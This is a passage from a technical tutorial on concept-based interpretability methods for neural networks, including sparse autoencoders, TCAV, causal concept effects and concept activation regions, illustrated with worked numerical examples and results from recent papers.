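This gives another way to measure completeness, the share of a model's decisions that a set of concepts can reproduce. The score in the previous section, which *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced, compares accuracies on test pictures. The subspaces make it possible to use the model's weights instead. If w is the list of weights for a class, and w_rest is the part of it at right angles to every concept, one can write:

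completeness = 1 − ‖w_rest‖² / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With ‖w‖ = 5 and ‖w_rest‖ = 3, completeness is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. The two versions can disagree. If activations hardly ever point along w_rest, the concepts may reproduce nearly every decision even though the weights give only 0.64.

We can also divide completeness among overlapping concepts by averaging how much each one adds over every possible order of adding them. Suppose "shell" alone reaches 0.5, "beach" alone reaches 0.3, and both together reach 0.6. Adding "beach" gains 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after "shell", so its average contribution is 0.2. Adding "shell" gains 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after "beach", so its average contribution is 0.4, and the two contributions add up to 0.6. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, and Yeh and colleagues call its use here ConceptSHAP.

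High completeness doesn't make concepts easy to understand. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) note that the original method draws concepts on a coarse grid, so the regions are blocky and often ignore the edges of objects. Their revision cuts out candidate regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines that people drew. It also masks the rest of the picture inside the layers of the network being explained, which avoids having to stretch segments or fill the gaps with a colour.

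They then showed 41 people a picture with one concept highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class the highlighted part belonged to. A single random guess would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 43% | 46% |
| Original multi-dimensional method | 31% | 50% |
| 2025 revision | 70% | 67% |

The original method's concepts were often recognisable individually but too similar to tell apart. ACE did far worse here than in its own odd-one-out test, probably because distinguishing two parts of the same object is harder than noticing a picture that doesn't belong. Although the study covered only ten classes, it found human hands among the concepts for the tailed frog.

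### Sparse autoencoders

These methods usually find about ten concepts per class. A layer of a language model has to represent far more, including legal terms and the Byzantine Empire, and according to the superposition hypothesis it represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This could be possible because each input contains only a few of them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover all of these concepts as a dictionary, and they call each entry a latent.

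For an activation x, the autoencoder computes:

- encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activity of one of the m latents, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most latents to zero. Training uses no labels and adjusts the weights W and the constants b to lower the average loss over millions of activations.

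For example, take a layer of only two numbers and a dictionary of three latents, with the directions "shell" = (1, 0), "sand" = (0, 1) and "water" = (0, −1). The encoder uses the same directions and subtracts 0.1 from each result, the decoder adds no constant, and λ is 0.2. A turtle on a beach has the activation x = (2.0, 1.5):

- shell: 1 × 2.0 + 0 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.9
- sand: 0 × 2.0 + 1 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4
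- water: 0 × 2.0 − 1 × 1.5 − 0.1 = −1.6, which ReLU turns into 0

The reconstruction is 1.9 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) = (1.9, 1.4). Its squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 × (1.9 + 1.4) = 0.66, and the loss is 0.68. Without the subtraction, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the penalty, and so the loss, would be 0.70. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder's values for every concept slightly too low. Many recent designs avoid this with TopK, which keeps the K largest entries of z, sets the others to zero and drops the penalty.

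"Sand" and "water" are opposite ends of one line here, but they need two latents because z can't be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that the usual designs all split opposites this way. Their alternative keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, positive or negative. In one example, a single latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a layer of 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Between 80 and 320 of the latents were active at a time.

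### Naming what the search finds

A latent starts out as a number in a list, such as latent 5,888. For image models, an early way to name such things was Network Dissection, which uses pictures in which people have outlined and labelled every object, texture and colour. The method marks the region where a neuron is strongly active and compares it with each labelled region:

overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

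If a neuron is active over 400 pixels, the sand covers 500, and 300 pixels are in both, the overlap is 300 / (400 + 500 − 300) = 0.5. The neuron gets the label with the highest overlap across the whole dataset, if that overlap is high enough. The label can only come from the dataset's list, which is partly why the two probe datasets in the previous section gave the same neuron different names, "pool table" and "horse".

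*Discover-then-Name* (2024) avoids outlines by using CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and names each latent by comparing it with the representations of words from a large vocabulary.

For text, researchers mostly have a language model write the names. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method. A program collects texts in which a latent is strongly active and others in which it is not, then asks the language model what the first group shares and the second lacks. This produced names such as "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" and "a person named Katie or Kathryn" from speeches in the US Congress. Some concepts don't depend on particular words. For example, the latent for the Byzantine Empire was active in English, French and Spanish passages in a general text collection.

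### Checking a name

A language model will nearly always come up with some name, so the name needs testing on examples that it did not see when it wrote it. *Description fidelity* is how well a name predicts when the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three tests:

- *Simulation* has a language model predict, from the name alone, how active the latent will be at each word, and correlates the predictions with the real values. It is accurate but expensive.
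- *Detection* shows it whole passages and asks which ones activate the latent.
- *Fuzzing* marks certain words in each passage and asks whether they are the ones that activate it.

Suppose a latent is named "beaches", and a detection test uses 100 passages that activate it and 100 that don't. The language model picks 80 of the active passages and correctly rejects 70 of the others. Fidelity is the average of the two success rates, (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average fidelity of 0.72 for one set of 32,768 latents, tested with the same numbers of passages.

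But a name that scores 0.75 can still be far too broad. Suppose the latent is active in 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the name would pick out 80 of the 100 active ones and 2,970 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so fewer than 3% of the passages that fit the name would activate the latent. The test largely hides this because it uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

A plausible but wrong name can also pass a test if the test examples are too easy. A latent that is active only for turtles on sand may get the name "turtle", and the name will pass if the inactive examples are all pictures of cars and kitchens. Adding pictures of turtles at sea, where the latent is inactive, would reveal the mistake.

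### Whether the concepts are the model's own

If a list of named latents were an inventory of what the model knows, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the overall similarity of their directions was as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

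For the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the latents were shared. For a larger dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Older designs with a penalty overlapped more than TopK ones.

Latents that appeared in several runs had better descriptions on average, but a high description score did not guarantee that a latent would appear in another run. One latent was described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a fidelity of 0.87. Its closest match in the other autoencoder was a latent for single characters inside longer words. An auditor who trained only the other autoencoder would have missed the court citations.

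More training data helps, but the gains come more slowly than one might hope. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows results for two designs on Gemma 2 2B. "Same counterpart" means that a latent's encoder and decoder directions are matched to the same latent in the reference, and "strict match" adds the 0.7 threshold. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of activations.

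| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million tokens, and description fidelity didn't improve consistently with more data. The usual quality scores therefore would not have shown that most of the BatchTopK latents did not match. In one moderately similar pair, the latent from an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens was described as being about cancer and other medical topics, and its counterpart in the reference as being about mathematical expressions and code. It isn't clear how high the percentage of matching latents could go, since Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that even two runs on the full data would not match completely.

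Another check is to run the method on models that should contain no learned concepts. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe the latents. In the larger models, these descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained models, though the gap was wider in the small ones. Scores fell to chance only when each word got a new random representation every time it appeared.

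A likely reason is that text itself has structure. If "lion" always enters a random network as the same list of numbers, a latent can pick it out later, and "the word lion" accurately describes that latent. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while latents from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. So a description that covers many different wordings is better evidence than a high score that the model has learned something.

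Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version, the latents' directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Every latent would therefore count as unchanged by the 0.7 threshold used for comparing runs. Other versions kept either the decoder's or the encoder's directions fixed. For interpretability, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. They were somewhat worse at reconstruction, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.85.

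They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so they could check which directions the autoencoders recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which suggests that autoencoders can work as intended but that rare concepts are hard to recover.

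### Replies to the reproducibility problem

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues argued in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026) that the missing latents matter less than their number suggests. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. On average a latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs, but most reappeared either nearly every time or hardly ever. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to bits of spelling or punctuation. Switching them off did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity.

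They also found that unstable latents in different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. This can happen because two autoencoders can cover the same subspace with latents that don't match individually. The finding fits the idea behind multi-dimensional concept discovery, that some concepts need several directions. The region's effective dimension is around 60% of the layer's, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. But a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run worked nearly as well on another, which chance overlap doesn't easily explain.

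This reply is reassuring for someone who wants a summary of what a layer mostly does, but less so for an auditor. A rarely active latent has little effect on average, yet it may still determine the output when it is active. The rare patterns that Yang and colleagues planted in training images were of this kind.

If one autoencoder misses things, another option is to use several. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combines eight in two ways. *Bagging* trains them separately from different seeds, pools their latents and averages their reconstructions. *Boosting* trains each one on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. In the worked example above, the first autoencoder left an error of (0.1, 0.1), which the second would learn to represent.

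Stability here is the average similarity between each latent and its closest match in other training runs. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.63 for bagging and 0.58 for boosting, compared with 0.27 for a single autoencoder with as many latents as the eight combined. Bagging also produces near-duplicate latents, which make it harder to remove a concept. When 20 latents were switched off to remove gender information from a profession classifier, boosting worked best, and bagging worked worse than the single large autoencoder. Bagging and boosting both take several times as much computation as training one ordinary autoencoder.

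Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from many runs, but removed duplicates and kept the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, an autoencoder built from these latents could reconstruct activations about as well as a normal one. This method is probably the better choice if another team needs to be able to find the same latents, while boosting suits someone who wants to miss as little as possible. Neither method shows that the model uses the concepts. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses, which seems right on the current evidence.

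### When to specify concepts and when to discover them

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. A concept is "unknown" in their sense if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if it is a familiar one like surprise. They point out that the best-known negative results about autoencoders all start from a known concept. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. In another, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than autoencoders at making a model talk about a given subject.

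The detection result is unsurprising, because the latents are computed from the activation and can't contain more information than it does. An autoencoder's advantage is that it provides a list to search. Researchers have used such lists to find which concepts predict how many people click on a headline and to describe what datasets contain. The distinction between the two kinds of task may be weakening, since Zhu and colleagues report that their design matches or beats a standard method that needs labelled examples of each concept.

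For now, it makes sense to specify a concept when someone can already name it. An auditor who wants to know whether a skin classifier relies on rulers should collect pictures with and without them, since a search might not find a latent for rulers. Discovery is more useful when a model fails and nobody knows why, as with the biologists' misclassified turtles. If a search suggests "watermark", the biologists can collect new pictures with and without watermarks and test it like any other specified concept. That test doesn't depend on the autoencoder or its seed. If the search finds nothing, they should still test any rare cue they have reason to worry about, because the search is most likely to miss rare concepts.

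## Measuring which concepts a model relies on

Suppose an auditor suspects that a turtle classifier relies on beaches, either from the start or because a search suggested it. The best-known method for measuring this reliance is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced along with the vectors. It estimates whether moving a network's activation slightly towards "beach" would raise the score for "turtle".

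### The TCAV procedure

To test "beach" for the leatherback class, an auditor would:

1. Collect pictures of beaches and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the direction at right angles to it, pointing to the beach side, is the concept activation vector v. Scale v to length 1.
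4. For each leatherback picture, calculate how fast the class score h would rise if the activation moved along v. This is the directional derivative S = ∇h · v, where the gradient ∇h lists how fast h rises with each number in the activation.
5. Report the share of leatherback pictures for which S is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

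Suppose the layer outputs three numbers. For one picture, the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and v is (0.6, −0.8, 0). Then S = 0.2 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.52, so moving towards "beach" would raise the leatherback score for this picture. If S is positive for 42 of 50 leatherback pictures, the TCAV score is 42/50 = 0.84.

The last step is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. In one layer of a network that Kim and colleagues examined, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its scores were inconsistent across runs, so the test rejected it. In every layer that passed the test, "striped" ranked as the most important texture. Yeh and colleagues describe a slightly different check, which compares the concept's scores with those of "concepts" whose examples are themselves random pictures.

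A significant score isn't necessarily a large one. If 500 runs have an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic is 0.02 / (0.1 / √500) ≈ 4.5, which is highly significant although the concept lowers the class score nearly as often as it raises it. The score also doesn't reflect the size of S. A concept with S = 0.001 for every picture scores 1.0, while one with S = 5 for 84% of them scores 0.84. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that accounts for size.

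The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. In the layer just before the output, the class score is usually a weighted sum of the activation's values, so the gradient is the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate values like 0.84 come from earlier layers, so it makes little sense to compare scores from different layers directly.

To tell closely related concepts apart, the auditor can replace the random pictures with examples of the other concepts. For example, training a classifier to separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones gives a relative vector, which indicates whether a network responds to stripes in particular or to any busy texture.

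Kim and colleagues applied the method to two standard image classifiers. Many results were unsurprising, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines, but "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron". They also tested a network that grades photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy. For grade 1, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give those aneurysms less weight. This is a good use of TCAV because the network's errors independently supported the explanation.

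### The caption experiment

Such scores are hard to check when nobody knows what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore used the captioned pictures of cabs and cucumbers, where accuracy on pictures without captions roughly showed what each network relied on. They made one vector from each class's pictures and another from its captions, with all other pixels shuffled. For cabs, the picture vector had a high TCAV score in all four networks, which matched their good accuracy without captions. For cucumbers, the picture vector's score and the accuracy without captions both rose as wrong captions became more common in training.

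TCAV therefore passed, but the comparison covers only two classes and four networks. The picture and the caption were also easy to separate, unlike many concepts in ordinary photographs.

To test saliency maps, the experiment had fifty online workers each judge one network, trained with captions that were either always right or always wrong. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10. The 52% success rate is the share of these judgements that were correct. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or chose the wrong one. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not.

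Yeh and colleagues, who include Kim, describe the result differently in a 2022 chapter. They write that 52% of users identified what the model depended on from saliency maps, while users given TCAV scores almost always did. The original paper doesn't mention any users being given TCAV scores. The claim is plausible, since anyone told that the picture scored 0.9 and the caption 0.2 could say which was higher, but that would mainly show that people can compare two numbers. The published experiment doesn't measure how well people understand TCAV.

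### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A network can represent a concept without using it. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, give the extreme case of a network that only copies its input. Its activations would contain every concept a person could label in the picture. For this reason, researchers usually use only simple classifiers to look for concepts, and TCAV uses the gradient of the class score as well as the concept's direction.

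However, the gradient doesn't fully solve the problem. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough pictures, the network still learned to ignore colour, and its answer stayed the same when the researchers changed only a bar's colour. Yet TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. When both colours were equally common in both classes, the score was zero.

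A simplified network shows how this could happen. Suppose a layer has two numbers, one for orientation (positive for vertical) and one for colour (positive for green). The score for "vertical" depends only on the first, so its gradient is (1, 0). If the auditor's examples of "green" are mostly vertical and the colour number is a little noisy, the linear classifier can separate green from red better by using both numbers. The concept vector might then be (0.6, 0.8). This gives S = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 for every picture, so the TCAV score for "green" is 1.0 even though colour has no effect on the score for "vertical".

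If half the green examples and half the red ones were vertical, the vector would be close to (0, 1) and S would be close to zero. The sign of S would then vary from run to run, so the significance test should reject the concept.

### Changing the concept and watching the output

A more direct test is to change the concept and see whether the output changes. One way is to remove the concept's direction from the activation:

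a′ = a − (a · v) v

The beach turtle in the first section had the activation a = (0.2, 1.5, −0.3) and scored 1.02 on the beach direction v = (0, 0.8, 0.6). Removing that direction gives (0.2, 1.5 − 0.816, −0.3 − 0.612) = (0.2, 0.684, −0.912), which scores zero for "beach". The auditor then runs the rest of the network on this activation and compares the new turtle score with the original. It helps to remove an equally large piece in a random direction as a control, because the beach vector may contain more than the beach and the altered activation may be unlike any the network normally computes.

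The other way is to edit the input. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where E is the average over images I, and do(C = 1) means putting the concept into every image while leaving everything else alone. This is different from comparing the images that happen to have the concept with those that don't. Suppose 50 street scenes contain a car and 50 don't, and there are bicycles in 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. A perfect bicycle detector has an average output of 0.9 for scenes with cars and 0.1 for scenes without, a difference of 0.8. If an editor adds a car to every scene, or removes it from every scene, the bicycles stay where they are and the average output is 0.5 both times. The causal effect of "car" is zero.

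The definition assumes that someone can change one concept while keeping the others fixed, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other. It also averages the effect over images, so the result would be zero for a concept that raised the score by 0.4 in half of the images and lowered it by 0.4 in the other half. The result can depend on how someone changes the concept, since pasting the same cut-out car into every scene is different from photographing streets with more cars.

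Some edits are much harder than adding a car. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier for "doctor", one would ideally replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximate such edits with a generative model trained on the classifier's own training data. They acknowledge that this model can learn the same correlations and add cars when used to add bicycles, so it probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

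Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, measure how often changing a concept would be enough to change a model's answer, which they call the probability of sufficiency. They trained classifiers on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "grey hair", and edited the pictures with an image generator. One classifier labelled people as young or old. It classified 1,505 people without grey hair in the test set as young, and grey hair would have been enough to change its answer to old for 32% of them (58% of the men and 18% of the women). Adding glasses would have changed 0.2% of the answers.

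A second classifier predicted whether people were labeled attractive in the dataset. The table compares the two methods for people whom the classifier classified as unattractive. The sufficiency scores cover only young people, while the TCAV scores cover all ages.

| Change | Sufficiency, women | TCAV, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.977 |
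| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.214 | 0.011 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.714 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.660 | 0.306 | 0.646 |

Some of the gap exists because the methods count different things. TCAV counts any rise in the score, however small, while sufficiency counts only changes large enough to change the answer. A concept could therefore raise the score for 99.5% of women but change the answer for only 3.4%. This can't explain the result for men's eyebrows, where removing the arch changed the answer far more often than adding it did. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV vector for arched eyebrows also represents concepts that tend to occur with them, which could include makeup. The edits may also contribute to the gap, since the generator drew some concepts badly (its grey hair was noticeably poor) and a classifier can react to the flaws.

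Anyone who edits one concept must also decide whether to change the other concepts it affects. When Bjøru and colleagues added makeup to women without it and changed nothing else, 35% of the classifier's answers switched to "attractive". When they also let the makeup alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, as it would in life, 41% switched. The 35% measures the classifier's response to makeup alone, while the 41% estimates what would happen if a woman put some on. That estimate depends on a diagram of which concepts cause which. They drew this diagram partly by asking a language model, so an auditor who uses one like it should have someone who knows the subject check it.

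| Test | What changes | Needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Nothing, since it estimates the effect of a tiny change from the gradient | Examples and access to gradients | The vector includes correlated concepts |
| Removing a direction | The activation | Examples and access to activations | The change removes too much, or the network holds the same information elsewhere |
| Editing inputs | The picture or text | An editor or a generator | The edit changes other things or looks unnatural |
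| Average causal effect | Many inputs, with the concept on and then off | Edits that work across the whole set | Opposite effects cancel out |

For the turtle classifier, editing is the best choice if the auditor can do it well, because it tests what they care about and needs no concept vector. TCAV takes much less work, so it makes sense to use it to choose which concepts to edit.

### Removing latents from a language model

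Researchers often remove a latent, one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, from a language model by setting its activity to zero. Until recently, many of them judged a latent's importance by how closely its activity followed a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that this can be very misleading. In one task, a statistical method selected 39 latents and ranked them by how strongly their activity was associated with the behaviour. Removing the top latent barely changed the model's probability of the word "Turkish". Removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though it changed the activation only a quarter as much.

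The gradient predicted both results closely. The prediction multiplies the gradient by the actual change to the activation, whereas TCAV multiplies it by a vector of length 1. Suppose the gradient of the log-probability is (0, 0.14). A change of (4, 0) is large but at right angles to the gradient, so its predicted effect is 0. A change of (0, 1) has a predicted effect of 0.14 on the log-probability, which multiplies the probability by e^0.14 ≈ 1.15, about the increase seen for "Turkish". The approximation gets worse when the gradient changes a lot between the old activation and the new one.

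Other experiments show that removing latents often does change a model's predictions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested 100 latents per layer whose weights linked them to a coherent set of words. Because any sufficiently large change to an activation will have some effect, it paired each with a control latent that had no such meaning, was active at the same place in the same prompt, and had a direction of nearly the same length. It measured the effect of removal by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's next-word predictions stay the same and grows as they shift. Depending on the model and layer, the median was 0.02–0.38 for the meaningful latents and 0.0001–0.005 for the controls, so the lowest median for the meaningful latents was four times the highest for the controls.

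*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied latents that respond to just one token, which leaves little doubt about how to name them. The study examined 3.9 million latents from six models. Deleting such a latent lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer (86%). In early layers the deletion disrupted the layers that followed, and in late layers it changed the output directly.

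The results depended heavily on the autoencoder. For LlamaScope, a published family of autoencoders, the token recovered to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, so a token that was the model's third choice would end up sixth or better. Cho and colleagues interpret these latents as locally redundant. An auditor who removes one latent and sees no effect therefore can't conclude that the model ignores the concept, because other latents may carry the same information. Removing the whole group of related latents is a fairer test.

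Generalising from one kind of text is also risky. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point to earlier work in which a latent for refusing requests, found in text formatted as a chat, didn't carry over to ordinary web text. They add that one intervention often changes several behaviours, and that several latents can appear to control the same behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how consistent a latent's effects are across contexts. Until such measurements are routine, an auditor should test "refuses the request" on chats, documents and code, and report each result separately.

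### Concepts that don't lie in one direction

TCAV needs a flat boundary between activations with the concept and those without it, which may not exist. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that sorts tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose it places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), which are the corners of a square. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can recognise every animal. But no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones, because each pair is at opposite corners.

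To fix this, they represent a concept as a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They define the concept density at a point as its average similarity to the examples with the concept minus its average similarity to those without. Similarity is high for nearby points and falls towards zero with distance. If similarity is e^(−d²), where d is the distance, a new animal at (0.9, 0.8) has similarities of 0.951 to the tiger, 0.001 to the zebra, 0.039 to the lion and 0.026 to the cow. The density of "striped" is then (0.951 + 0.001)/2 − (0.039 + 0.026)/2 ≈ 0.44. It is positive because the animal is close to the tiger, even though it is far from the zebra. For large sets of examples, they fit a standard classifier with a curved boundary, which is faster to use.

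This classifier recognised concepts much more accurately than a linear one on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, especially in later layers. For each class, Crabbé and van der Schaar then measured the share of examples whose activations fall in the concept's region, and compared it with the true share that have the concept, according to human labels. The correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for the three datasets, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. For example, TCAV associated yellow wings with American crows, which are black.

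However, this share measures how often the concept is present, not whether it affects the answer. If every picture of a leatherback showed a beach, the share for "beach" would be close to 1 even for a network that ignored beaches. In that case, TCAV should not match the true proportions, so its lower correlations don't prove that it measures reliance badly.

The same caution applies to their medical example. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 men, and could read each man's tumour grade from its activations with 90–100% accuracy. Because the grade was not among the inputs, they conclude that the network had discovered it. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the inputs, so a classifier might recover it from any layer that retained those scores.

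An auditor could test whether a network uses a concept with several clusters by editing the input, which requires no assumption about the concept's shape inside the network. The auditor could also replace the single vector in TCAV with the direction in which the concept density rises fastest at each picture's activation.

### Concept vectors that include the background

If the examples of "turtle" all show a beach, the vector for "turtle" may partly represent sand. Schwalbe and colleagues measured how common this problem is across more than 50 concepts and seven networks. They trained a vector to mark the part of a picture that shows a concept. Then they cut the objects out of test pictures, pasted them onto new backgrounds and, as in Network Dissection, measured how much the marked region overlapped the object.

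The background often clearly affected overlap. For aeroplanes, one set of vectors had 27% less overlap in engine rooms than on an average background, and 12% more in open country. Overlap for potted plants was 16.5% lower in gardens. The garden result may come partly from labelling, because a vector that correctly marked the garden's own plants would count as wrong.

Schwalbe and colleagues worry most about animals on roads, because a driving system must recognise them there, but their figures suggest the effect is small. For the red fox, overlap was only 1–2% below average on roads, compared with about 15% below in engine rooms. Street signs are more worrying, because their overlap was 5–10% below average on roads, where most of them are.

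The remedy is to paste the training examples onto random backgrounds too. Vectors trained this way did better on altered pictures and lost little or nothing on the originals. One new background per example was enough. If a vector still fails on some backgrounds, the network may represent the concept differently on them, which is more important to know than a flaw in how the vector was trained.

### Concepts that occur together

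Random backgrounds don't help separate two concepts that belong to the same object. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that text can show which. The model is choosing a gender based on profession if the neuron represents "doctor", but only translating what the sentence says if it represents "male".

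An auditor can separate them by finding or writing examples that have one concept without the other, such as sentences about female doctors and male nurses. An auditor who suspects that two concepts overlap can collect equal numbers of examples with both, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. For the coloured bars, this would have meant 25 bars of each combination of colour and orientation, instead of a sample in which 90% of the green bars were vertical. If a combination is too rare to find, the auditor has to generate examples or report a result for the pair rather than for either concept alone.

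### Finding spurious concepts from a model's mistakes

All of these tests need a concept to start with. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) combines an automatic search with a test of reliance. The method needs no labels for the suspected bias, but it needs pictures with correct class labels, including some that the network gets wrong.

Their main experiment uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while in testing the background is unrelated to the bird. When the network misses a waterbird, the bird's own features are still in the picture, so the missing evidence is probably the water. When it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the misleading evidence is probably the water too. The method looks for concepts that follow this pattern:

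1. Cut up the pictures that the network classifies as waterbirds and factorise the activations of the pieces into ten concepts, as in CRAFT.
2. For each mistake, calculate the gradient of the loss L, which measures how wrong the answer is, and move the activation in the direction that corrects it: a′ = a − d∇L, where d is the size of the step. The network's weights don't change.
3. Work out which concepts are active before and after the step.
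4. For missed waterbirds, take the share in which a concept appears minus the share in which it disappears. For landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, take the share in which it disappears minus the share in which it appears. The average of these two numbers is the bias score.

Suppose the step adds "sea" to 30 of 40 waterbirds mistaken for landbirds and removes it from none, for a score of (30 − 0)/40 = 0.75. Among 20 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, it removes "sea" from 13 and adds it to 1, for a score of (13 − 1)/20 = 0.60. The bias score is the average, (0.75 + 0.60)/2 = 0.675. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept with a bias score above 0.55 as spurious.

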